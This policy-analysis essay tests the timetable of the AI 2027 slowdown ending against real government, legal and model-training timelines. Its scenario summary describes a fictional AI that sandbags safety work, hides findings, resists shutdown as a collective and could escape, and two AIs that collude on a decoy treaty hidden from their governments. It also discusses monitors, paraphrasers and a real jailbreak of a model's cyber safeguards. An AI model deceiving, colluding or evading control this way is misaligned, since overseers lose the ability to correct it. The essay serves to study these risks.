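# Could the slowdown ending of AI 2027 happen on its own timetable? The speed of its lab, government and treaty actions

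## What the slowdown ending depicts, month by month

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company builds AI systems that outperform people at every intellectual task within about three years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and loses control of its AIs, which kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, the US government gives it most of its domestic rivals' computing power, and the United States and China agree on a treaty that each side can check. These three steps all happen between October 2027 and the US presidential election of November 2028. Even a reader who doubts that such AI will exist on those dates can ask whether a laboratory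 and two governments could act that fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on AI 2027. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues write in *AI 2027* (2025) that they kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

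The dates in AI 2027 are tentative. Its authors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

### How the story reaches October 2027

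AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, an invented firm that stands for whichever American laboratory is in front. Its rivals trail it by three to nine months. DeepCent is its invented Chinese competitor. Both depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%.

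OpenBrain's strategy is to use its models for AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a laboratory improves its algorithms with AI doing the work than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, one week brings the advances that would otherwise take ten weeks. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run but excludes gains from adding chips. It is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

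The technical change that matters most for what follows comes in March 2027. Until then the models write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act, and researchers can read this "chain of thought". In a model named Agent-3, OpenBrain adds what AI 2027 calls neuralese, which feeds the model's internal number patterns back into it. These patterns may carry over a thousand times more information per step than a written word, and people cannot read them. The model's long-term memory takes the same form, and many copies can share it. When they wrote the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew of no leading company that had built a frontier model this way. They concede that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English.

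Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers set out in a document called the Spec. It quietly underperforms on the safety research most likely to expose it, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Two kinds of evidence reveal the misalignment. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been deliberately doing them badly. Researchers have also trained probes to spot signs of deception in the model's internal activity, and these go off when the task gives no reason for deception.

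The evidence against Agent-4 falls short of proof, but the safety team writes a memo asking the company to shelve it, bring back Agent-3 and have Agent-3 design a transparent replacement. The leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

### The plans officials had already drafted

By October, the government already has contingency plans. The White House draws them up in August 2027, alarmed by the speed of the research, in case America's lead comes under threat. One relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and contracts for national defence. The government would take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon gets orders to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

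A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Officials and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI, reasoning that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the US government prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese overtures fail.

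Older arrangements also help. OpenBrain has worked under a Defense Department contract since 2026. Military and intelligence staff joined its security team after China stole an earlier model in February 2027, and its employees have needed security clearances since May. When the White House wants a say in running the company, it amends the contract. So planning to seize compute begins at least three months before the order, and the contract used for government oversight is more than a year old.

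### From the leak to the election

Kokotajlo and colleagues date the events of the slowdown ending as follows.

| Month | What people or AIs decide | What is in place |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up the Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. | OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, later shuts the model down, and trains Safer-1. |
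| November 2027 | The president uses the DPA against the five leading American rivals. | OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. |
| December 2027 | American and Chinese diplomats discuss a slowdown and agree on nothing. | Washington tightens export controls and orders tracking hardware for chips. |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain lets Safer-2 start work on its successor. | Safer-2 matches the Agent-4 of October. |
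| February 2028 | The president chooses to outrace China. | Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, DeepCent-1 150. |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain goes ahead although some researchers beg for more time. | Safer-4, the first superintelligence. |
| June 2028 | A US–China summit fails. | Still no agreement. |
| July 2028 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 bargain, and both governments accept the treaty. | Work on replacing the chips begins. |
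| August 2028 | Both countries start converting chip factories and upgrading data centres in step. | The authors expect the job to take several months. |
| October 2028 | – | New chips are a "significant minority" of the total. |
| November 2028 | The vice president wins the election. | The replacement is still under way. |

The Oversight Committee, a joint body of company executives and government officials, controls OpenBrain. Its vote is close. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so a switch by two members would change the outcome.

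The faction that wants to go fast is still strong, and Agent-4 keeps running after the vote. OpenBrain first locks the memory bank that the copies of Agent-4 share. Half a million copies must now write to each other in English, where weaker models can read every message. OpenBrain then vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers (specialists in giving AI systems the intended goals). This makes the team, which had about ten people with real experience, five times as large. The team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier and asks each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another. The team works out from the contradictions that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden the results. That persuades the leadership to shut it down.

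Safer-1 also dates from October. OpenBrain builds it with Agent-4's help, starting from the early training of Agent-2, an older model, and removing the neuralese. Safer-1 is much weaker than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. The researchers learn from those thoughts how its training went wrong, and by January they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

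The slowdown itself therefore lasts about three months. In January OpenBrain is back to where it stood in October, and in February the president rejects a deal with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". After the slowdown, OpenBrain resumes the race with much more compute.

That stock comes from the November merger, which goes smoothly because the heads of the rival companies consent to it. They bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and all of them must approve changes to the Spec. OpenBrain gets 50% of world compute rather than the full American share of 70%, because the rest is in small clusters, runs critical services or would take too much work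 to secure.

Human negotiators repeatedly fail to reach a deal with China before AIs succeed. In December 2027 diplomats consider several options, including a full pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have already worked on verification, ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement (an appendix sets out the technical options). One candidate is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a device in or around a chip that reports or limits what the chip computes. The talks fail for political reasons, as neither government wants to look as if it has given in and neither trusts the devices enough. In June 2028 the Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, the Chinese decline to hand over the model for inspection, and the talks collapse again.

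The July agreement begins when DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese leaders' knowledge and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two superintelligences agree to divide the resources of space between them, and for the public they write a decoy treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. To enforce it, they will design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will replace their old chips with the new ones under international monitoring. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but Beijing learns only of the decoy treaty.

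So the verified agreement arrives nine months after the vote. The two AIs expect it to hold once a supermajority of chips on each side runs the new system, because an attacker would then have to defeat its own infrastructure first. In October 2028 only a "significant minority" of chips run it, although the two sides can make cheating harder before they finish by replacing their most important chips early. The treaty is working but incomplete when Americans vote.

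### A forecast its authors do not recommend

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say explicitly that the slowdown ending is not advice. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They endorse slowing down over racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches. They call the slowdown ending's assumptions about technical alignment optimistic and describe it as a way to "muddle through" with some luck. Their own recommendations came later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* of July 2026.

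A story built backwards from a good outcome will tend to include the steps that outcome needs, at the speed it needs them. If a step would take longer than the month it gets, that would count against the slowdown ending as a forecast, but it would not show that AI 2027 proposed a bad policy, because the ending doesn't propose one.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made this criticism more forcefully in April 2025. His essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI but giving only his own views, praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path. He describes the slowdown as an exercise in hope that contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects Agent-4 to have read *AI 2027* itself, foreseen the committee's vote, and either escaped its data centres or set up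 a dead man's switch beforehand. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight, not a different kind of mind. He thinks that if one country rolled back its models, the other would leap ahead, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would continue the work elsewhere.

Most of this concerns whether anyone would make the decisions, or whether the AI would let them. Harms's remarks about method bear more directly on timing. He argues that a story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out the wars, scandals and court cases that delay real projects, so it commits the planning fallacy, underestimating how long a job will take. He grants that such a story can hardly avoid this, since any particular mishap is unlikely. He also finds the Oversight Committee plausible, but expects that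 any government takeover of the laboratories would take time and that employees' loyalty to their own companies would hinder it.

### Order time and completion time

Each row of the table involves two durations that are easy to confuse. Order time runs from an alarm to a binding decision, and completion time runs from that decision to the result it calls for. Engineers can take a year to carry out an order that a president signs in an afternoon, and a treaty can take years to negotiate but only days to implement.

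If the October leak is the alarm, AI 2027 allows less than a month for the order to slow down, and then only the rest of October for Safer-1. The DPA order follows in November, and by December OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, so the merger takes about a month to complete. The treaty order comes nine months after the leak. The scenario leaves the treaty's completion date open, and at the election, at least three months after the order, most of the chips still have to be replaced.

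Counting from September, when the safety team circulated its memo, adds as much as a month to every order time. The DPA plan existed in August, before any alarm about Agent-4, so the few weeks between the leak and the seizure of compute measure only how long a government takes to use a plan it already has.

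## From a warning to an order: how fast Washington can stop a model

In the slowdown ending, a leak, a public outcry, a White House decision, a committee vote and the shutdown of Agent-4 all have to happen in October 2027. Different people control each step, and each step can stall for its own reasons.

The leak needs one employee with the memo and a newspaper willing to print it. OpenBrain has made that less likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that when its staff had to get security clearances in the spring, the company sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they would talk. Workers at real laboratories have been willing to speak up as a group. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that they were asking for Washington's help in building a slowdown plan. But signing a petition with a thousand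 colleagues is much safer than passing a secret memo to a reporter, and a leaker could come forward within a day or never.

The outcry takes only days in the story. Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The subpoenas could slow the response, since the people Congress wants to question would also have to investigate Agent-4.

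The president and a few advisers make the White House decision. They expand OpenBrain's defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, and consider replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest. Two parties can sign a contract amendment in a day, though staffing a new committee takes longer. The committee then hears from worried researchers, who want to stop all internal use of Agent-4, and from executives who think the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. That offer is probably the most likely cause of delay at this step, because it would let nervous members feel they had acted.

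After the vote, OpenBrain's staff have to gather evidence before the leadership will switch Agent-4 off. A real case from June 2026 gives some idea of how long the government's part takes and how long the technical argument afterwards can take.

### The June 2026 order, hour by hour

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 the San Francisco AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public, with strong safeguards to stop it helping with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defensive use.

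Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor after a dispute in February over military use of Claude. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, when it learned that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that organisation without any such threat. According to a *Washington Post* report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out.

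The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out, but he had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

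Accounts differ on what happened Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. People close to the company say it first heard of the demand in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, which gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. They say the caller cited a national security threat but did not explain it. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things. The models were still up when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m.

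At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it decided to cut off everybody. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter meant taking the models offline and rang Lutnick that night, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

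The programmer Simon Willison timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Fable answered just before 9:58 p.m. and failed at 9:59.

The order time was about a day, counted from Jassy's call, and the completion time was 4 hours and 38 minutes. Counted from the earlier threat over foreign access, the order time was closer to two weeks. As in AI 2027, the government had considered its options before the warning came.

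Commerce could also act alone. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic objected to the letter in public but obeyed it the same evening.

### An export order for a model that stayed at home

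The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Applying one to an AI model was new, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Commerce cited two authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's lawyers call it unprecedented to use these grounds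 for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world.

Much of the legal argument is about whether a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's country. But a user of Fable never receives its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the same bureau explained that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, and that a bill now before Congress would give the department power over such use, which suggests it doesn't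 already have that power.

Commerce's best answer is probably that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model comes close to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called "distillation". Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the regulations leave out compiled software even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

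None of this delayed the order. The lawsuit that both legal analyses discuss was filed on 23 June, 11 days after the letter, by a customer with employees in Canada, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A company determined to resist could sue much sooner, but courts also take time. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the company sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which an appeals court undid in April. A legally doubtful order can therefore hold for two or three weeks, and the October section of AI 2027 covers only about four.

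### What the 18 days were spent on

Officials gave the order before anyone had established what Amazon had found. Its researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. eWeek reports that the White House asked the NSA to check the findings and that the agency concluded users could strip away the safeguards. Kessler later told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

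Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. On the evening of the order, it complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. After more detailed testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. Other security experts made a similar case in an open letter to the administration.

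The order may have had a second motive. A person familiar with the matter said it came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, which a source close to Anthropic denied.

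The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met staff from the office of the national cyber director and from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing office. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse.

According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic hoped to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA decided that its changes weren't good enough and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and then agency heads approved one after another.

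The models came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reproduces the wording. The rest of the controls ended on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day.

Part of the delay arose because there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is, so in June Anthropic and the government had to argue about the fix and the standard for judging it at the same time. Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

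This was quick by Washington's standards. One source told Axios that the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical problem normally would. It still took two and a half weeks to agree about one way of prompting one model. In October 2027, OpenBrain's investigators face a much harder question: whether a system smarter than they are has been deceiving them. They could conceivably finish in three weeks, using a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies and help from the outside experts once OpenBrain has vetted them, but this is the October step most likely to overrun.

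### When Congress has to pass a law

The October steps need no new law, because the White House acts through a contract. A longer halt, or one that covered every laboratory, would probably need legislation. Three emergencies show how fast Congress can act.

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks, and panic spread to other states. President Herbert Hoover, who had lost the election and had weeks left in office, could not agree on a joint response with his successor, Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt took office on 4 March. Two days later he closed every bank in the country, relying on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law. Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House, where most members had not seen a printed copy. Treasury officials, including some of Hoover's, had prepared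 much of the plan beforehand. The new Act also retroactively approved Roosevelt's actions under the 1917 law.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan asking for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House voted it down on 29 September by 228 to 205, and share prices fell steeply. The Senate passed a longer version on 1 October, and the House accepted it on 3 October. The Treasury then bought shares in the banks instead of the bad assets, making the first payments on 28 October.

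On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19. Senate Republicans published the first text of the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, on 19 March. The Senate passed it unanimously on 25 March, and it became law two days later. The first direct payments reached bank accounts around 11 April, and paper cheques took weeks longer.

| Emergency | Alarm to binding order | Proposal to law | Order to first result |
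|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | 23 days from Michigan's closure | 1 day | 4 days, when the first banks reopened |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days from Lehman's failure | 13 days | 25 days, to the first payments |
| CARES Act, 2020 | 14 days from the declared emergency | 8 days | About 15 days, to the first deposits |
| Fable and Mythos letter, 2026 | About 1 day from Amazon's call | No law needed | Under 5 hours, to the cut-off |

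Congress passed the 1933 bank law in a single day, but only after more than three weeks in which nobody with the power to act did so. If the alarm about Agent-4 went off in early October, a law passed as fast as those of 2008 or 2020 could arrive before the end of the month, leaving little time to carry it out. Voters could also see those earlier emergencies in closed banks and full hospitals. The public can't point to anyone Agent-4 has harmed, and opponents of a halt can say that China is two months behind.

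Roosevelt's bank holiday resembles the Fable order more closely than the statutes do. In both cases the executive stretched an old law and stopped something overnight. Restarting took longer because officials first had to decide which banks, or which safeguards, were sound.

### What players do in crisis exercises

Exercises offer some evidence about the choice itself. Kokotajlo and his co-authors value their tabletop games mainly for forcing players to be concrete about what a more capable AI would do. The games are a weak test of timing because the same group designed them and wrote the story, and because a player can announce a shutdown without waiting for lawyers or engineers.

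RAND, the American policy research organisation, has run exercises that start closer to the alarm. In one, players act as senior members of the National Security Council while AI agents of unknown origin attack American infrastructure. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI acting on its own, and they had to choose a response before they could be sure who was responsible. The leaked memo makes the decision somewhat easier because it names the model, but Agent-4's guilt remains uncertain because the probes that flagged it also give false alarms.

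Real officials in June 2026 did not wait for certainty, but they feared a familiar kind of danger, that hackers and perhaps a foreign power would get hold of a powerful tool. Nobody was asking them to believe that the tool had aims of its own, so the Fable case does not weaken Max Harms's doubt that political leaders would take misalignment seriously.

### Stopping a model that runs the laboratory

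Fable was also much easier to stop than Agent-4 would be. Anthropic could refuse requests from Fable's outside customers while its older models kept working. Agent-4 has no customers and does most of OpenBrain's research. It also looks after the company's cybersecurity while China is trying to break in.

OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, which changes which legal tools would work. The June letter led Anthropic to cut off the public only because the company could not tell foreigners from Americans. OpenBrain's remaining staff have security clearances, so it knows who they are, and an identical letter would let the Americans among them keep working with Agent-4. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 would not help much either, because it sets up a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government up to 30 days before public release. AI 2027 describes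 a similar gap in Britain, where OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the AI Security Institute before deployment but defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the British government learned nothing. The defence contract would work better, provided it already exists.

The June order had some effect inside the laboratory. Anthropic's foreign employees were not allowed to use either model for the two weeks until the second letter, and Axios reported that the company felt the effect immediately. But the company did not have to hand over the running of its defences to another system in an evening.

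AI 2027 deals with this by stopping Agent-4 in stages. Locking the shared memory could plausibly take only hours, and older models such as Agent-3 do not need to take over the research until the team has finished questioning the frozen copies. OpenBrain therefore does not have to replace Agent-4 overnight after the committee's vote, which makes the October dates easier to believe. But stopping in stages also leaves a hostile system in place for days or weeks after it knows that its makers suspect it.

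That is the basis of a common objection, which Harms shares, that Agent-4 would not wait passively. It handles security, so it could see the lock coming. Besides preparing an escape, it might have let a rival steal a copy of it, or tried to sway the committee by quietly leaking damaging facts about the cautious members.

Kokotajlo has acknowledged the force of this criticism and offered several replies. Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but much worse at office politics. If it were persuasive enough to swing the vote, the result would be the race ending, which the scenario already contains. The committee might decide where Agent-4 could not observe it, then lock the memory before Agent-4 could react. An early escape attempt would also be very dangerous for Agent-4, because failure would expose it. He added that no player in the project's games had tried the moves that critics suggest,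 but allowed that this might be because the players lacked imagination.

In the scenario, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being switched off, since that happens constantly in ordinary research. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, and it depends on the shared memory, so locking that memory targets the part of Agent-4 that would resist.

The reply about secrecy is the weakest. Engineers would have to plan, write and test the lock without alerting the system that guards their computers, and AI 2027 describes none of that preparation in October. The emergency shutdown system that officials and OpenBrain agree on in August could have provided that preparation, if the company had built and rehearsed it before Agent-4 took over security in September. If it were installed later, Agent-4 would be guarding it too.

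## Rebuilding a more transparent model in a month

OpenBrain needs a working model while it investigates Agent-4, because its researchers can barely follow the work their AIs do and DeepCent keeps developing its own AI. So while the alignment team questions frozen copies of Agent-4, OpenBrain trains a replacement, Safer-1, which is running by the end of October. Research that labs published in 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how long this takes and whether the new model would be as transparent as the story needs.

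### How OpenBrain makes Safer-1

Laboratories build a large language model in two main stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A laboratory can post-train the same base model many times in different ways.

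In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to the pretraining of Agent-2, the model it used before neuralese arrived with Agent-3 in March. It leaves neuralese out of both the new model's reasoning and its long-term memory. The new model, Safer-1, has to reason in written English, as the models of 2025 did.

The researchers then avoid training the written reasoning. They score Safer-1 on its results and give no extra points for thoughts that look honest or harmless, because a model can learn to write such thoughts without changing what it does.

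Safer-1 could still hide messages inside ordinary-looking sentences, for instance through its choice between two synonyms. This is called steganography, and OpenBrain makes it difficult with paraphrasers, programs that reword a passage to keep its meaning but remove any code hidden in the wording. On large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 writes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out. A copy with a hidden purpose would have to conceal it from the other two while using words that the monitors can read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suspect that a model this good at AI research would require stronger techniques, which they expect researchers to have at least explored by 2027.

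In the scenario, Agent-4 helps train its own replacement because people working unaided could not keep up. Its help makes the one-month timetable more plausible, but it also makes the new model harder to trust. People already needed several days to double-check what Agent-3 did in one day, and Agent-4 is much faster. Checking all of its work on Safer-1 would take people far longer than October, so the team would have to leave most of the checking to older models.

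### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and testing at today's speed

Pretraining a large model can take months. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which works out at about two months. AI 2027 estimates that a run of 10²⁸ calculations, ten times as many as for its fictional Agent-0, would take 150 days in the data centres OpenBrain was building in late 2025.

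By September 2027 OpenBrain has many more chips, and Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train on a large share of them. The scenario's figures suggest this run used roughly 4 × 10²⁸ calculations. At that rate the older 150-day job would take about five days, so a shortage of chips would not rule out training a new model from scratch in October.

A month is probably too short to pretrain a new base model and then post-train it. A pretraining run as big as Agent-4's would take most of the month, leaving too little time for post-training. Even a five-day run normally comes after weeks of preparing data and testing settings on small models, and it would produce a base model that nobody had worked with. OpenBrain's staff have been post-training Agent-2 since January and know how it behaves, so reusing it makes a one-month rebuild conceivable.

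AI labs probably do this already. A late-2025 essay, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, infers that OpenAI built GPT-5 on the base model of the earlier GPT-4.1. The evidence is indirect. GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff is June 2024, more than a year before its release, and OpenAI charges similar prices for the two models.

The computing needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. DeepSeek needed only about 200 hours on 512 chips to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on top of V3. Leading American companies have since used far more. According to the same essay, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. If the two stages need about the same amount, reusing a base model saves only about half of the computing.

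OpenAI's publication dates are another clue to how long a new model takes. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that family of models, on 9 July, and the system card for the successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight weeks later. The company must have worked on both at once for a while, so Astra took longer than eight weeks to build. Smaller revisions come faster. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists separate May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. Safer-1 falls between a monthly revision and a new flagship, because it keeps an old base but needs new reinforcement learning from near the beginning.

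Outside safety testing can be very short. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour but did not take this as strong evidence, partly because the time was so short and partly because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest.

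Safer-1 has to meet an easier standard than a public release, because OpenBrain expects it to be misaligned and needs to know only that people can follow its thoughts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate whether a reader can understand the reasoning and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. This check takes hours or days. A full argument that monitoring makes a model safe requires much more. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a laboratory would also have to establish what its model can do without writing down its reasoning, and that the methods for making such an argument still need significant work.

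| Stage | Evidence from real models | Estimate for Safer-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About two months for DeepSeek-V3 | None, because OpenBrain reuses Agent-2's |
| Reinforcement learning | About eight days for R1-Zero; as much computing as pretraining for Grok 4 | Two to four weeks |
| Safety testing | Three days of outside testing by Apollo for GPT-6 Astra | One to two weeks, some of it during training |

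These rough estimates add up to three to six weeks. OpenBrain doesn't have all of October, because the leak, the new committee and its vote come first. If the vote took place by about the tenth, Safer-1 would be ready at the end of the month only if the work took about three weeks, the fast end of the range. A lab working at today's speed would more likely finish in mid-November. Starting from scratch would probably push Safer-1 into 2028.

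### From Safer-1 to Safer-2

OpenBrain knows how to build Safer-1, but Safer-2 requires giving a model the goals in the Spec, and in November nobody knows how to do that.

The team uses Safer-1 to test different training environments, reads the reasoning of the resulting models, and compares it with what the Spec asks for. Most of these models are misaligned too, and the researchers use each failure to adjust the next attempt. They might hide from the model, for part of its training, that it is in training, so that it has less opportunity to fake good behaviour. They might also have copies argue against each other so that a judge can spot false claims, and spend 40% of the training compute on alignment instead of 1%. By January they have a method that works. Safer-2 has the same architecture as Safer-1, so people can still read its thoughts.

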